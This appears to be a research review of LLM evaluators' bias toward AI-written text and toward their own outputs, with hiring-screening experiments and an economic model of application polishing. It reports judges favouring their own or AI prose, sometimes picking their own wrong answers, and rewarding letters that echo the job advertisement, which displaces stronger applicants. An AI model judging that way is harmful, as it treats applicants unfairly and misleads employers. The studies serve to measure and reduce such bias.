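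The same five models then chose between the two texts in each pair. The prompts asked them to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Both texts described the same item, so neither choice could get the customer a better product.

Many models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Llama did so 73% of the time on the product pairs. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed each pair twice, in both orders. A model that always takes the first option then chooses the AI text half the time, so this habit can't create a preference for AI text, but it can make one look weaker. In their example, a model takes the first option 80% of the time and otherwise chooses the AI text 90% of the time. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which looks like a mild preference.

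As a benchmark, the researchers hired 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, to compare the human texts with those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text.

| | GPT-4's text, human raters | GPT-4's text, AI judges | GPT-3.5's text, human raters | GPT-3.5's text, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
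| **Paper abstracts** | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| **Films** | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested eight judges on products and papers. Seven preferred GPT-4's text, choosing its product descriptions 83% to 95% of the time (Mixtral most often) and its paper abstracts 70% to 82% of the time. The eighth, a very small model called Qwen1.5-4B, chose almost at random. GPT-3.5's product descriptions won less often, from 62% of the time with GPT-4 as judge to 79% with Mixtral. The prompt for the product descriptions had led to some overselling, but a plainer prompt changed most judges' rates for GPT-4's text by three points or less, so exaggeration explains little of the preference.

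### What six raters can settle

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. They reason that if AI prose had real merits, human readers would notice them too. Yu objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025) that amateur writing may be less polished than a model's, so some of the preference could reflect real quality. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that shops often hire professionals to describe their products and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They agreed that the comparison needs more raters.

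The six raters made a few hundred choices about each kind of item, but many choices by one person mostly repeat that person's taste, so the sample is closer to six than to several hundred. That is probably enough for products, where the gap between people and models is 53 points for GPT-4's text. Six people with unusual tastes are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The gaps on abstracts and films are at most 17 points, and six people are too few to show whether gaps of that size are real. The size of the gap also depends on how "no preference" answers are counted. In the 2024 data, raters chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. GPT-4's share is 60% if the "no preference" answers are included in the total and 65% if they are left out.

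More raters would make the human average more reliable, but it would still measure the raters' tastes. A research assistant may not notice when one abstract gives specialists more useful detail. The 2024 version of the study acknowledges that models might be "superhuman" shoppers and treats its evidence of bias on papers as inconclusive. A better test would use outcomes, such as how often buyers return a product after choosing it from a human-written or model-written description.

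The product result still matters for submissions, because rewriting a description made models much more likely to choose the same product. If the raters were right that the new descriptions were no more helpful, rewriting is a form of gaming that takes no skill.

### A taste that models share

The 2024 version's subtitle said that models favour "their own" content, but a general preference for AI text would produce the same averages. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published data to separate the two. Five writers and five judges give 25 combinations for each kind of item, and Żatuchin models the share of choices that go to the AI text as

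share = average + writer effect + judge effect + γ (only if writer and judge are the same model) + noise

The writer effect accounts for text that every judge favors, and the judge effect accounts for a judge that favors all AI text. The remaining term, γ, is a model's extra preference for its own text. Each model is paired with itself once and appears equally often in the other combinations, so γ equals the average of the five own-text shares minus the average of the other twenty.

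On products, models chose their own text over human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text over human text 77.5% of the time. The figures were 60.5% and 61.5% on abstracts, and 67.4% and 62.0% on films. Over all three, γ, the extra preference for a model's own text, was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the answer affects its business, though the data are public.

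So the models in this experiment mostly shared a preference for AI text. That would mean an applicant's letter polished with one model should appeal to whichever model the employer uses. Żatuchin cites similar evidence from Wu and colleagues, who worked out rules describing which kinds of web pages are preferred by search tools built on Gemini, GPT and Claude. They found that 79–84% of the rules were common to all three.

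### Whether models recognise their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) introduced the idea that models favour text because they recognise it as their own. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model was then shown pairs of summaries and asked, in separate questions, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and other models 73.5% of the time.

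The researchers had no human ratings of quality, so they detected favouritism by comparing the scores that pairs of models gave their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 0.7 out of 1 against GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. These scores add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if both models were measuring the same quality. The actual scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, so both models must sometimes have preferred their own summary of the same article.

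Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes this preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The training had not made the summaries better, since the models slightly preferred the summaries they had written before it.

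Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence and acknowledge that they did not control for quality. Their control tasks also don't rule out another explanation. In both the recognition test and the quality test, the model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes.

### Real quality and wrong answers

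*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, which have right answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. When only one of two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

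When its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because it made few mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that this harmful kind of self-preference was stronger in more capable models and weaker when judges reasoned at length before deciding.

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily showing favouritism, because someone who can't solve a problem is usually bad at marking it too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, it is failing to spot mistakes, whoever made them. Over 37,448 comparisons, this failure accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. The result was similar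 when both wrong answers contained the same mistake, so it doesn't depend on the judge sharing one error and not the other.

The favouritism disappeared on the news summaries from the recognition experiment. Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which summaries were worse, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18–23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, as long as GPT-5 judges summaries fairly.

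Some self-preference remained elsewhere. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models', though this result rests on only 50 wrong answers. The correction also removed less of the effect on some open-ended tasks, which are more like judging a cover letter. It removed about 79% on general instructions, compared with nearly all on maths. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict helped less consistently than Chen and colleagues had reported, and sometimes made things worse.

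### Familiar wording

A model may favour its own text without recognising it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that models give high scores to wording close to what they would produce themselves, in effect treating probable text as good text. According to Żatuchin's summary, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to predictable text regardless of who had written it.

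Familiarity would explain a preference for AI text in general as well as for a model's own. Models learn from much of the same material, so a model may predict another's prose nearly as well as its own. Żatuchin also cites an experiment by Z.-Y. Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, which suggests that style matters a good deal. But Laurito and colleagues did not analyse the style of their texts, so familiarity is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their result.

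Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed wording from the comparison by having ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 gave its own sets an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92. A gap like this can reflect general popularity as well as self-preference, because some models' sets were popular with most judges. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for popularity and for how generous each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. The average preference for a model's own sets was then 0.003 points.

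This is the best evidence here on models from 2026, and it suggests that they don't favour their own choices when their own phrasing is absent. But the models never judged prose, and people made none of the sets, so this evidence doesn't show whether newer models still prefer AI prose to human prose.

### Labels

Telling a judge who wrote a text has its own large effect on the judge's choice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts and vote for the best post on each topic. Without labels, each model chose its own post 45–50% of the time. When the posts were correctly labeled, Claude's votes for its own posts rose from 47% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45% to 11%. When Claude's posts were labeled as Gemini's,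 Claude voted for them only 18% of the time.

All three judges tended to favour the name "Claude" and mark down the name "Gemini", so reputation may explain these results better than self-preference. Chae and colleagues avoided brand names by labelling a set either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

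A label can also turn models against AI text. In the first experiment of *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human, and the models did so more strongly. A second experiment found the same bias, with an effect of 25.8 percentage points, across different kinds of AI model. Cover letters don't usually come with such labels, but if an employer asks applicants to declare their use of AI and passes the answer to a model, those who admit using it could lose more from the declaration than they gain from the AI's prose.

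### A penalty for writing without AI

Laurito and colleagues fear that AI evaluators will impose a "gate tax". People who want a fair hearing will have to pay for a good writing model, and those who can't or won't pay will lose opportunities. Their experiments support the premise of this argument, at least for models from 2024 and earlier. On products, AI judges chose AI text far more often than people did, and GPT-4's text did much better than GPT-3.5's, so access to a better model was an advantage.

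We can only guess how large the penalty is in a real selection. The experiments compared two descriptions of the same item, so the evaluator could choose only on the text. Suppose an evaluator scores applicants out of 100 and AI prose adds 2 points. An applicant who uses AI will always beat an equally good one who doesn't, but AI prose won't change the result when one applicant is 10 points better than the other. The penalty depends on how close real applicants are and how much the evaluator relies on their prose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines the question in hiring.

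Laurito and colleagues also didn't measure what access to AI costs or who goes without it. If a free or cheap model writes nearly as persuasively as the best one, the "tax" is small for anyone willing to use AI and falls mainly on people who don't want to or don't know how. Refusing to use AI would also hurt applicants more if all models shared the same preference, because someone rejected by one employer's model would probably be rejected by the next employer's too.

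They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that models react partly to signs of race, class or nationality in human writing. AI prose would then do better because it lacks those signs, and the penalty could be heaviest for people with the least access to good models. In their most speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account and only they can use the best writing models. If those agents preferred one another's offers, people could lose business to them and couldn't buy the same advantage.

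## Hiring experiments with AI on both sides

Two teams have tried to measure how much an applicant's choice of writing tool matters when the employer also uses a language model to evaluate applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, compared summaries written by jobseekers with versions written by a model, and found that most models chose their own version far more often than the jobseeker's. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, gave every applicant an AI-written letter and found much smaller differences between writing models. Both teams used the same public collection of résumés, so differences between applicants probably don't explain the contrast.

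### The same applicant described twice

The latest version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, from June 2026, uses 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations. Jobseekers wrote them on the website LiveCareer before language models were in wide use. Each résumé includes a summary of the person's skills and aims, typically about 50 words long. The researchers removed this summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a model, and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

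The experiment used nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model compared the summary it had written with the applicant's own, in random order, and answered "A" or "B". The instruction was to choose the candidate with the stronger résumé, but the prompt contained only the two summaries and no job description.

Self-preference here is the gap between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the applicant's. If it picks its own 90% of the time and the applicant's 10% of the time, the gap is 80 percentage points. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with gaps from 26 to 98 points.

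These raw gaps could simply mean that the models write better summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated what each model would choose if the two summaries were equally good. Their regression accounts for length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and for how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. It produces a number β for the effect of the model's own authorship, which they convert into a gap:

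gap = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

The first term is the chance that the model picks its own summary, and the second is the chance that it picks the applicant's. For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds that it picks its own summary are e^β, or about ten to one. It would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9% of the time, a gap of 82 points. Six models had gaps between 67 and 82 points. Of the three smallest models, two had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the third had no gap.

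The AI summary wins 83% to 91% of comparisons. The corresponding range of 67% to 82% is not the share of wins, although Pagan and colleagues describe it that way.

### Better wording or more facts

The regression can't fully separate favouritism from quality, because tone and word length are only rough guides to whether a summary is useful. The model had also read the whole résumé and could put any of it into the summary. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version adds a university degree, two languages and four previous jobs. An employer would find those facts elsewhere in the résumé, but the evaluator never saw the rest of it.

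Xu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in a second version of the experiment by asking each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing information. For the six models with the strongest preferences, the gaps calculated from the published coefficients were 47 to 69 points. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 49. Extra facts may therefore account for part of the original result, but these six models still chose their own wording roughly three-quarters of the time or more.

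The researchers also hired 18 people online to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to choose their own summaries even when these readers judged the applicant's better. Only three readers judged each combination of writers, and they were not recruiters, so the result only modestly supports calling the preference a bias.

When both summaries came from models, the preferences were much weaker. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 points over Llama's. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by about 18 points, and Llama had almost no preference. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models mostly share a preference for AI text.

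### A simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. In each run they entered five people twice, once with their own summary and once with a version written by the evaluating model. That model, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3, then picked four of the ten entries for interview. If the model had no preference for either kind of text, two of the four places would go to AI summaries on average.

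Candidates with AI summaries took more than half the shortlist places in every occupation. Averaged over the three evaluators, they were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair. It is unclear whether the 60% is a ratio, because the paper sometimes uses "more likely" for percentage-point gaps. These candidates took about 2.5 of the four places if it is a ratio, and more than three if it is a gap.

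Real applicants differ in experience as well as wording, so style has less influence on who is chosen than in the simulation. The advantage also exists only because half the applicants wrote in their own words. If all ten had used AI, they would still be competing for four places. The simulation also can't show how much of the advantage comes from using the same model as the employer, because no applicant used a different one.

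### Telling the evaluator to ignore authorship, or outvoting it

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the preference. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to focus on the content of the résumés and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written them. In the second, they took a majority vote between the evaluator and two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had little or no preference for their own text. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points.

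| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well only for Llama. GPT-4o would still pick its own summary about 80% of the time.

Voting narrows the gap between how often AI and human summaries win, but adding two voters who chose at random would have produced much of the same reduction. Suppose GPT-4o picks the AI summary 91% of the time and the other two voters toss coins. Both coins favour the AI summary a quarter of the time and the human summary another quarter, and in those cases they settle the vote. In the remaining half, the coins disagree and GPT-4o decides. The AI summary then wins 25% + 0.5 × 91% = 70.5% of the time, and the gap drops from 82 percentage points to 41.

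Coin tosses would also halve the evaluator's preference for better applicants. Xu and colleagues could not check for this, because the two summaries in a pair always describe the same person. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested small models on invented résumés whose relative strength they had set themselves. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two extra voters, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in only 55% of pairs. Adding such models to a panel may reduce bias about style but also make an employer's decisions about applicants more random.

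### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan and colleagues asked what happens once every applicant has an AI-written letter. They chose ten job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and 50 CVs for each. A text-comparison program measured how similar each CV was to the advertisement. The 25 most similar CVs became the "high-fit" group, and the other 25, which showed some relevant background, became the "moderate-fit" group.

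Eleven models each wrote a letter for every applicant, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models run on companies' servers: three from OpenAI's GPT series and two each from Anthropic's Claude series, Google's Gemini series and DeepSeek. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. The models were instructed to write persuasive letters of 350 to 400 words and to leave out anything they were unsure about.

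The nine hosted models then scored each application from 1 to 10, repeating every score four times. They gave 18,000 scores to CVs alone, 198,000 to letters alone and 198,000 to CVs and letters together, or 414,000 in total.

The evaluators largely agreed on who the better applicants were. On the CV alone, high-fit applicants scored 4.20 on average and moderate-fit applicants 1.95, a difference of 2.25 points. The letters raised both groups' average scores but did not help to distinguish the groups. On the letter alone, the averages were 6.05 and 4.16. With both documents, the difference was 2.12 points, slightly less than with the CV alone.

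### How far the writing model moves a score

The preference gap measures how much an evaluator e favours letters by a writer w:

Δ(e, w) = average over all 500 applicants of [ s(e, c, w) − s̄(e, c) ]

Here s(e, c, w) is the score evaluator e gives applicant c when w wrote the letter, and s̄(e, c) is e's average score for that applicant across all eleven letters. If an applicant gets 6 with Gemini's letter and 5.5 on average, that applicant adds +0.5 to Gemini's gap. The applicant's qualifications cancel out because each comparison is between letters for the same person.

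When the evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest average gap in its favour, at +0.45 points, followed by GPT-4o-mini at +0.44. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at −0.53. When the evaluators could also see the CV, the largest gap in any model's favour was only +0.12, shared by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Scores are whole numbers, so a gap of 0.12 is equivalent to one extra point on about one application in eight.

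The ranking changed too. GPT-4o-mini dropped from +0.44 to −0.05, while GPT-5-mini rose from −0.12 to tie for first. The two laptop models stayed at the bottom. An applicant who wants to game the evaluation by choosing the right model would therefore need to know what else the evaluator reads.

Some evaluators favoured their own letters when they also had the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest gap, at +0.22, but the average evaluator also rated its letters 0.10 above the norm, so part of the gap reflects a shared preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

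Evaluators also differ in how much the writing model affects them, and which evaluator is most affected depends on the documents they see. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues ranked the eleven letters for each applicant and added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. On letters alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most partial evaluator and ranked its own letters about two places above the middle. When the CV was included, Gemini became the least partial and DeepSeek V3.2 became the most partial, ranking Llama's letters about three places below the middle. Testing an evaluator on letters alone could therefore mislead an employer who plans to show it both documents.

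### How a weaker applicant gets ahead

A gap of a tenth of a point doesn't tell an employer how many people end up on the wrong side of the line. Pagan and colleagues estimate this with a displacement test:

1. An evaluator ranks the 50 applicants for a job by CV alone. The top 25 count as strong and the bottom 25 as weaker.
2. Every strong applicant gets a letter by model A, and every weaker applicant gets one by model B.
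3. The evaluator scores the CVs and letters together, and the top 25 make the shortlist. A strong applicant keeps the place if there is a tie.
4. The displacement rate R is the share of the 25 strong applicants who lose their places to weaker ones.

Some strong applicants lose their places even when everyone uses the same model. Depending on the model, this happens to between 7.6% and 9.5% of them, or about 8% on average, which is two people in 25. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scores, though some of it may be the evaluator responding to what a letter says about a particular applicant. They subtract it to isolate the effect of unequal tools:

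net displacement = R(strong use A, weaker use B) − R(everyone uses A)

In the worst combination, the strong applicants used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Net displacement was 7.3 percentage points, or 1.8 people in 25. Counting the two who would have lost their places anyway, about four strong applicants in 25 missed the shortlist. Net displacement varied between evaluators, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and reached 12.8 points, or 3.2 people in 25, with GPT-4o-mini.

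Small differences in average scores can have this effect because many applicants near the cut-off have the same or adjacent scores. Suppose a strong applicant and a weaker one both score 3, and the strong one gets the last place on the shortlist. One extra point for the weaker one's letter would reverse the result. An applicant several points above the cut-off is unlikely to lose a place. The people who change places are therefore likely to be fairly similar, which limits how much worse the shortlist gets.

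The worst case also assumes that every strong applicant has the worst tool and every weaker applicant has one of the best. If both groups used the same mix of tools, the tools would help some strong applicants and hurt others. Pagan and colleagues call their estimates almost certainly lower bounds because people who write without AI may do worse still. That may be true of an individual's penalty, but 7.3 points is already an extreme case for a pool of applicants who all use AI.

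### Letters that echo the advertisement

To find out why evaluators favour some writers, Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of each letter, such as its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. For each evaluator, they ran a ridge regression, a method that estimates the effects of many overlapping features at once and keeps the estimates from becoming unreasonably large. The main analysis uses the scores evaluators gave when they saw only the letter, so it omits similarity to the CV.

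Closeness to the advertisement mattered most. A letter one standard deviation closer scored about 0.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.30 for readability, the next strongest feature. All nine evaluators rewarded closeness and longer words, and marked letters down for having more paragraphs.

Closeness to the advertisement accounts well for GPT-4o-mini's high standing on letters alone. Its letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average, which gives a predicted gap of 0.49 points (0.59 × 0.83), near the actual gap of 0.44. Other features account for the remaining difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost points because its letters were the hardest to read, but regained some because they used the longest words.

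A letter can resemble the advertisement because the applicant suits the job or because the model has borrowed the employer's phrases. The regression doesn't separate the two, so part of the 0.83 may be a sensible response to better applicants. But models do seem to borrow phrases, since letters for high-fit applicants resembled the CV slightly more than the advertisement, while letters for moderate-fit applicants resembled the advertisement more. This tendency was strongest in GPT-4o-mini's letters, and their advantage disappeared when evaluators could read the CV.

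Once AI could write proposals, human employers on Freelancer.com gave less credit to those that echoed the job post. The AI evaluators in this experiment still rewarded something similar, even though all the letters were AI-written. Employers learn from disappointing hires, but the models got no feedback on how any applicant turned out.

Pagan and colleagues also tested whether evaluators respond to anything about a writer that these features miss. With CVs and letters together, the job, the applicant's CV score and the evaluator's general strictness account for 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's identity raises this to 91.1%, and adding the text features instead raises it to 91.0%. The researchers conclude that any hidden "writer fingerprint" can have little effect. The similar totals fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the features also vary between letters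 by the same model and so could explain different variation than the writer's identity does. Editing the letters to change one feature at a time would be a stronger test.

### Why one result looks so much larger

Xu and colleagues made the models choose between texts, whereas Pagan and colleagues had them give ratings. A forced choice records which text a model prefers but not by how much. A model that would rate the AI summary 7.1 and the applicant's 7.0 can choose the AI summary every time.

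Other tests of AI evaluators support this explanation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated pairs of answers on a ten-point scale and also chose between them. The average ratings differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and chance could explain both differences. The models still picked winners, but often chose differently when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that adding irrelevant features flipped about 35% of choices between two texts but only 9% of judgments based on separate scores.

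Separate scores are not always stable, though. Chen and Xiao wrote 102 invented résumés in five styles, including an AI-polished one, without changing the facts. Six small open models (at most about 8 billion parameters) scored each résumé on its own. When both résumés in a pair changed from the original style to the same new one, the result of comparing their scores changed 29% to 46% of the time. Some of these changes were to or from a tie, so not all were reversals. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the six at spotting stronger candidates, 30% of comparisons changed. Larger models may be more stable.

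The kind of text being compared probably matters at least as much as the method of judging. Xu and colleagues used forced choices throughout, yet after controls the gaps were 67 to 82 points in comparisons with human writing and no more than about 18 points between GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. Pagan and colleagues compared only AI letters, so smaller differences were to be expected. What the evaluator can see also matters. Seeing the CV cut the largest gap in a model's favour by almost three-quarters, and the evaluators in the summary experiment never saw a CV.

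Newer models could be another reason, but neither study tests this directly. Both used GPT-4o-mini. It favoured its own summaries over people's by 68 points, but Pagan and colleagues estimate that it valued the style of its own letters less than the average evaluator did. The same model can therefore appear strongly biased towards its own writing or even biased against it, depending on what it compares that writing with.

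An experiment could settle much of this by adding letters that applicants wrote themselves to the second study and having the same evaluators rate them alongside full CVs. Until then, the penalty for writing without AI in a realistic screening remains unknown. There is better evidence for a difference between AI tools, but that difference mostly affects close decisions.

No employer made a decision in either study, and no one applied for a job. Pagan and colleagues matched people to advertisements by text similarity, whereas real applicants choose jobs they think they can do. Real applicants may also edit what a model gives them. "High-fit" means a CV resembles an advertisement, and a "strong" applicant in the displacement test is one whose CV the evaluator itself scored highly. Nobody knows which of these people would have done the job well, so neither study can show how much worse an employer's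 hires would become.

### Unequal access to writing models

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) argues that unequal access to generative AI, and unequal knowledge of how to use it, can harm employers as well as applicants by giving some people an unfair advantage and making hiring decisions less accurate. This concern is close to the problem of manipulation ability in Qian and Yu's model.

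Pagan and colleagues included the two laptop models to represent applicants who can't pay for a better one. With CVs and letters together, Llama 3.1 8B won 36% of its comparisons with other writers and DeepSeek-R1 8B won 42%, counting a tie as half a win. The hosted models won between 47% and 56%. Pagan and colleagues conclude that AI screening shifts opportunities towards people who can afford better tools, and call this "technological stratification".

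The gap between the models is clear, but it may not follow income as closely as this suggests. Running a model on a laptop takes some technical knowledge, and people who can't pay are more likely to use a free chatbot hosted by a company. Among the hosted models, the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini performed best, ahead of the flagship models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study also can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its small size.

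The forced choices between human and AI summaries suggest that people who don't use AI at all may face a larger disadvantage, the "gate tax" that Laurito and colleagues feared.

### Who pays for a wrong rejection

When a weaker applicant takes a stronger one's place on a shortlist, the employer has made two mistakes but will probably discover only one. A human interviewer may notice that the weaker applicant is a poor choice, but the stronger applicant is rejected without an explanation. Pagan and colleagues point out that the rejected applicant may well blame their own qualifications.

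The employer suffers too, through wasted interviews and perhaps a worse hire, but is unlikely to trace this to the evaluator. Applicants don't usually say which model they used, and the shortlist doesn't show who was wrongly left off. Even a careful interviewer would expect a few weak candidates. In the displacement test, about two of the 25 people on the shortlist were there by mistake when everyone used the same model, and the worst mismatch raised that to about four.

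Checks for discrimination might not reveal the problem, because they compare groups such as men and women, and users of a particular writing model are not a group that employment law protects. To find the effect, an employer would need to have several models rewrite the same applications and see whether the scores change.

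## How employers can screen when applications are easy to polish

An employer who no longer trusts application materials can give them less weight, even out the help applicants get, or collect different evidence. The best choice depends on why a good letter is no longer informative. In Qian and Yu's model, selection suffers when polishing becomes much easier for some applicants than for others, but polishing can become much easier for everyone without causing this harm.

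### A hurdle that some people clear by polishing

The employer in the model sees each applicant's record, such as credentials and work history, summed up in a number z. It cannot see x, the applicant's remaining quality. The applicant sends a report r, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, which amounts to a claim about x. Modest claims are free, while exaggeration costs

c((r − x)₊ / θ)

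Here (r − x)₊ is the size of the exaggeration, or zero if there is none, and θ is the applicant's manipulation ability, or skill at polishing. A higher θ lowers the cost of a given exaggeration. A job is worth 1 to every applicant, so nobody exaggerates at a cost above 1.

Suppose c(u) = u², and it is worthwhile for an applicant to exaggerate by at most θ. If θ is 1 for everyone and the employer hires people whose reports reach 4, exactly those with x of at least 3 get in. Someone with x = 2.9 would have to exaggerate by 1.1, and doesn't try because c(1.1) = 1.21 is more than c(1) = 1. If a new AI tool raises everyone's θ to 10, the employer can raise the required report to 13 and hire the same people as before.

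When θ varies across applicants, one with x = 0 and θ = 4 passes a hurdle of 4. An applicant with x = 3 and θ = 0.5 would need (1/0.5)² = 4 in effort to pass, and gives up. No other hurdle fixes this, because the employer can't tell which part of a report is quality and which is polish.

### Why the record wins in the end

As θ spreads out among people with the same record, reports lose their value and the best hiring rule converges to ranking applicants by z alone. Qian and Yu call this strategic feature collapse and prove that no rule can avoid it, even a complicated one that gives applicants with middling reports a 30% chance of a job.

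The proof compares two applicants with the same record. One is better by d, and the other has a higher polishing ability θ by D. Under any hiring rule, the better applicant's chance of being hired can exceed the other's by at most c(d/D), because otherwise the better polisher would gain by sending a similar report. With c(u) = u², a quality difference of 1 and a polishing difference of 10, the limit is one percentage point. As θ spreads out, polishing differences become much larger than quality differences in almost every pair. The better applicant can still have a much higher chance than the other if they also polish better, but then weaker applicants who polish slightly better than the better applicant will get in too. Averaged over θ, good and bad applicants have nearly the same chance of being hired.

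The result belongs to a line of research called strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. People change the data a decision rule uses, for example by opening extra credit cards, and the rule's designer has to anticipate this. Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed that differences in gaming ability make people's actions less informative. In 2022 they found that a designer who uses a weighted sum of data should put less weight on data that people can manipulate when gaming ability varies more widely. Qian and Yu extend that conclusion from weighted sums to all rules.

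The theorem shows which direction an employer should move as access to AI becomes more unequal, but not how far an employer in 2026 should go or how soon to stop reading letters. The value of reports can shrink arbitrarily slowly, depending on how θ is distributed, and Qian and Yu do not estimate that distribution for any real labour market.

### A second way in

Ranking by record alone shuts out people with thin records who would do the job well. Qian and Yu's remedy has two tracks. Applicants with records above a cutoff get jobs directly and send no report. Some of those below it may send one, and they get in if it meets a very high standard. The employer raises the cutoff slightly to make room for them.

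The hurdle works because polishing ability has a maximum. Suppose polishing ability, θ, is spread evenly between 1 and 10 among people with a given record, and the hurdle is 13. Nobody can exaggerate by more than 10, so everyone who passes has x of at least 3. Most good applicants still fail. For example, someone with x = 4 passes only if θ is at least 9, which is a 1 in 9 chance. If the maximum rises to 100 and the hurdle to 103, that chance falls to 1 in 99. The second track therefore admits few people, but they can be better than those they displace from the direct track.

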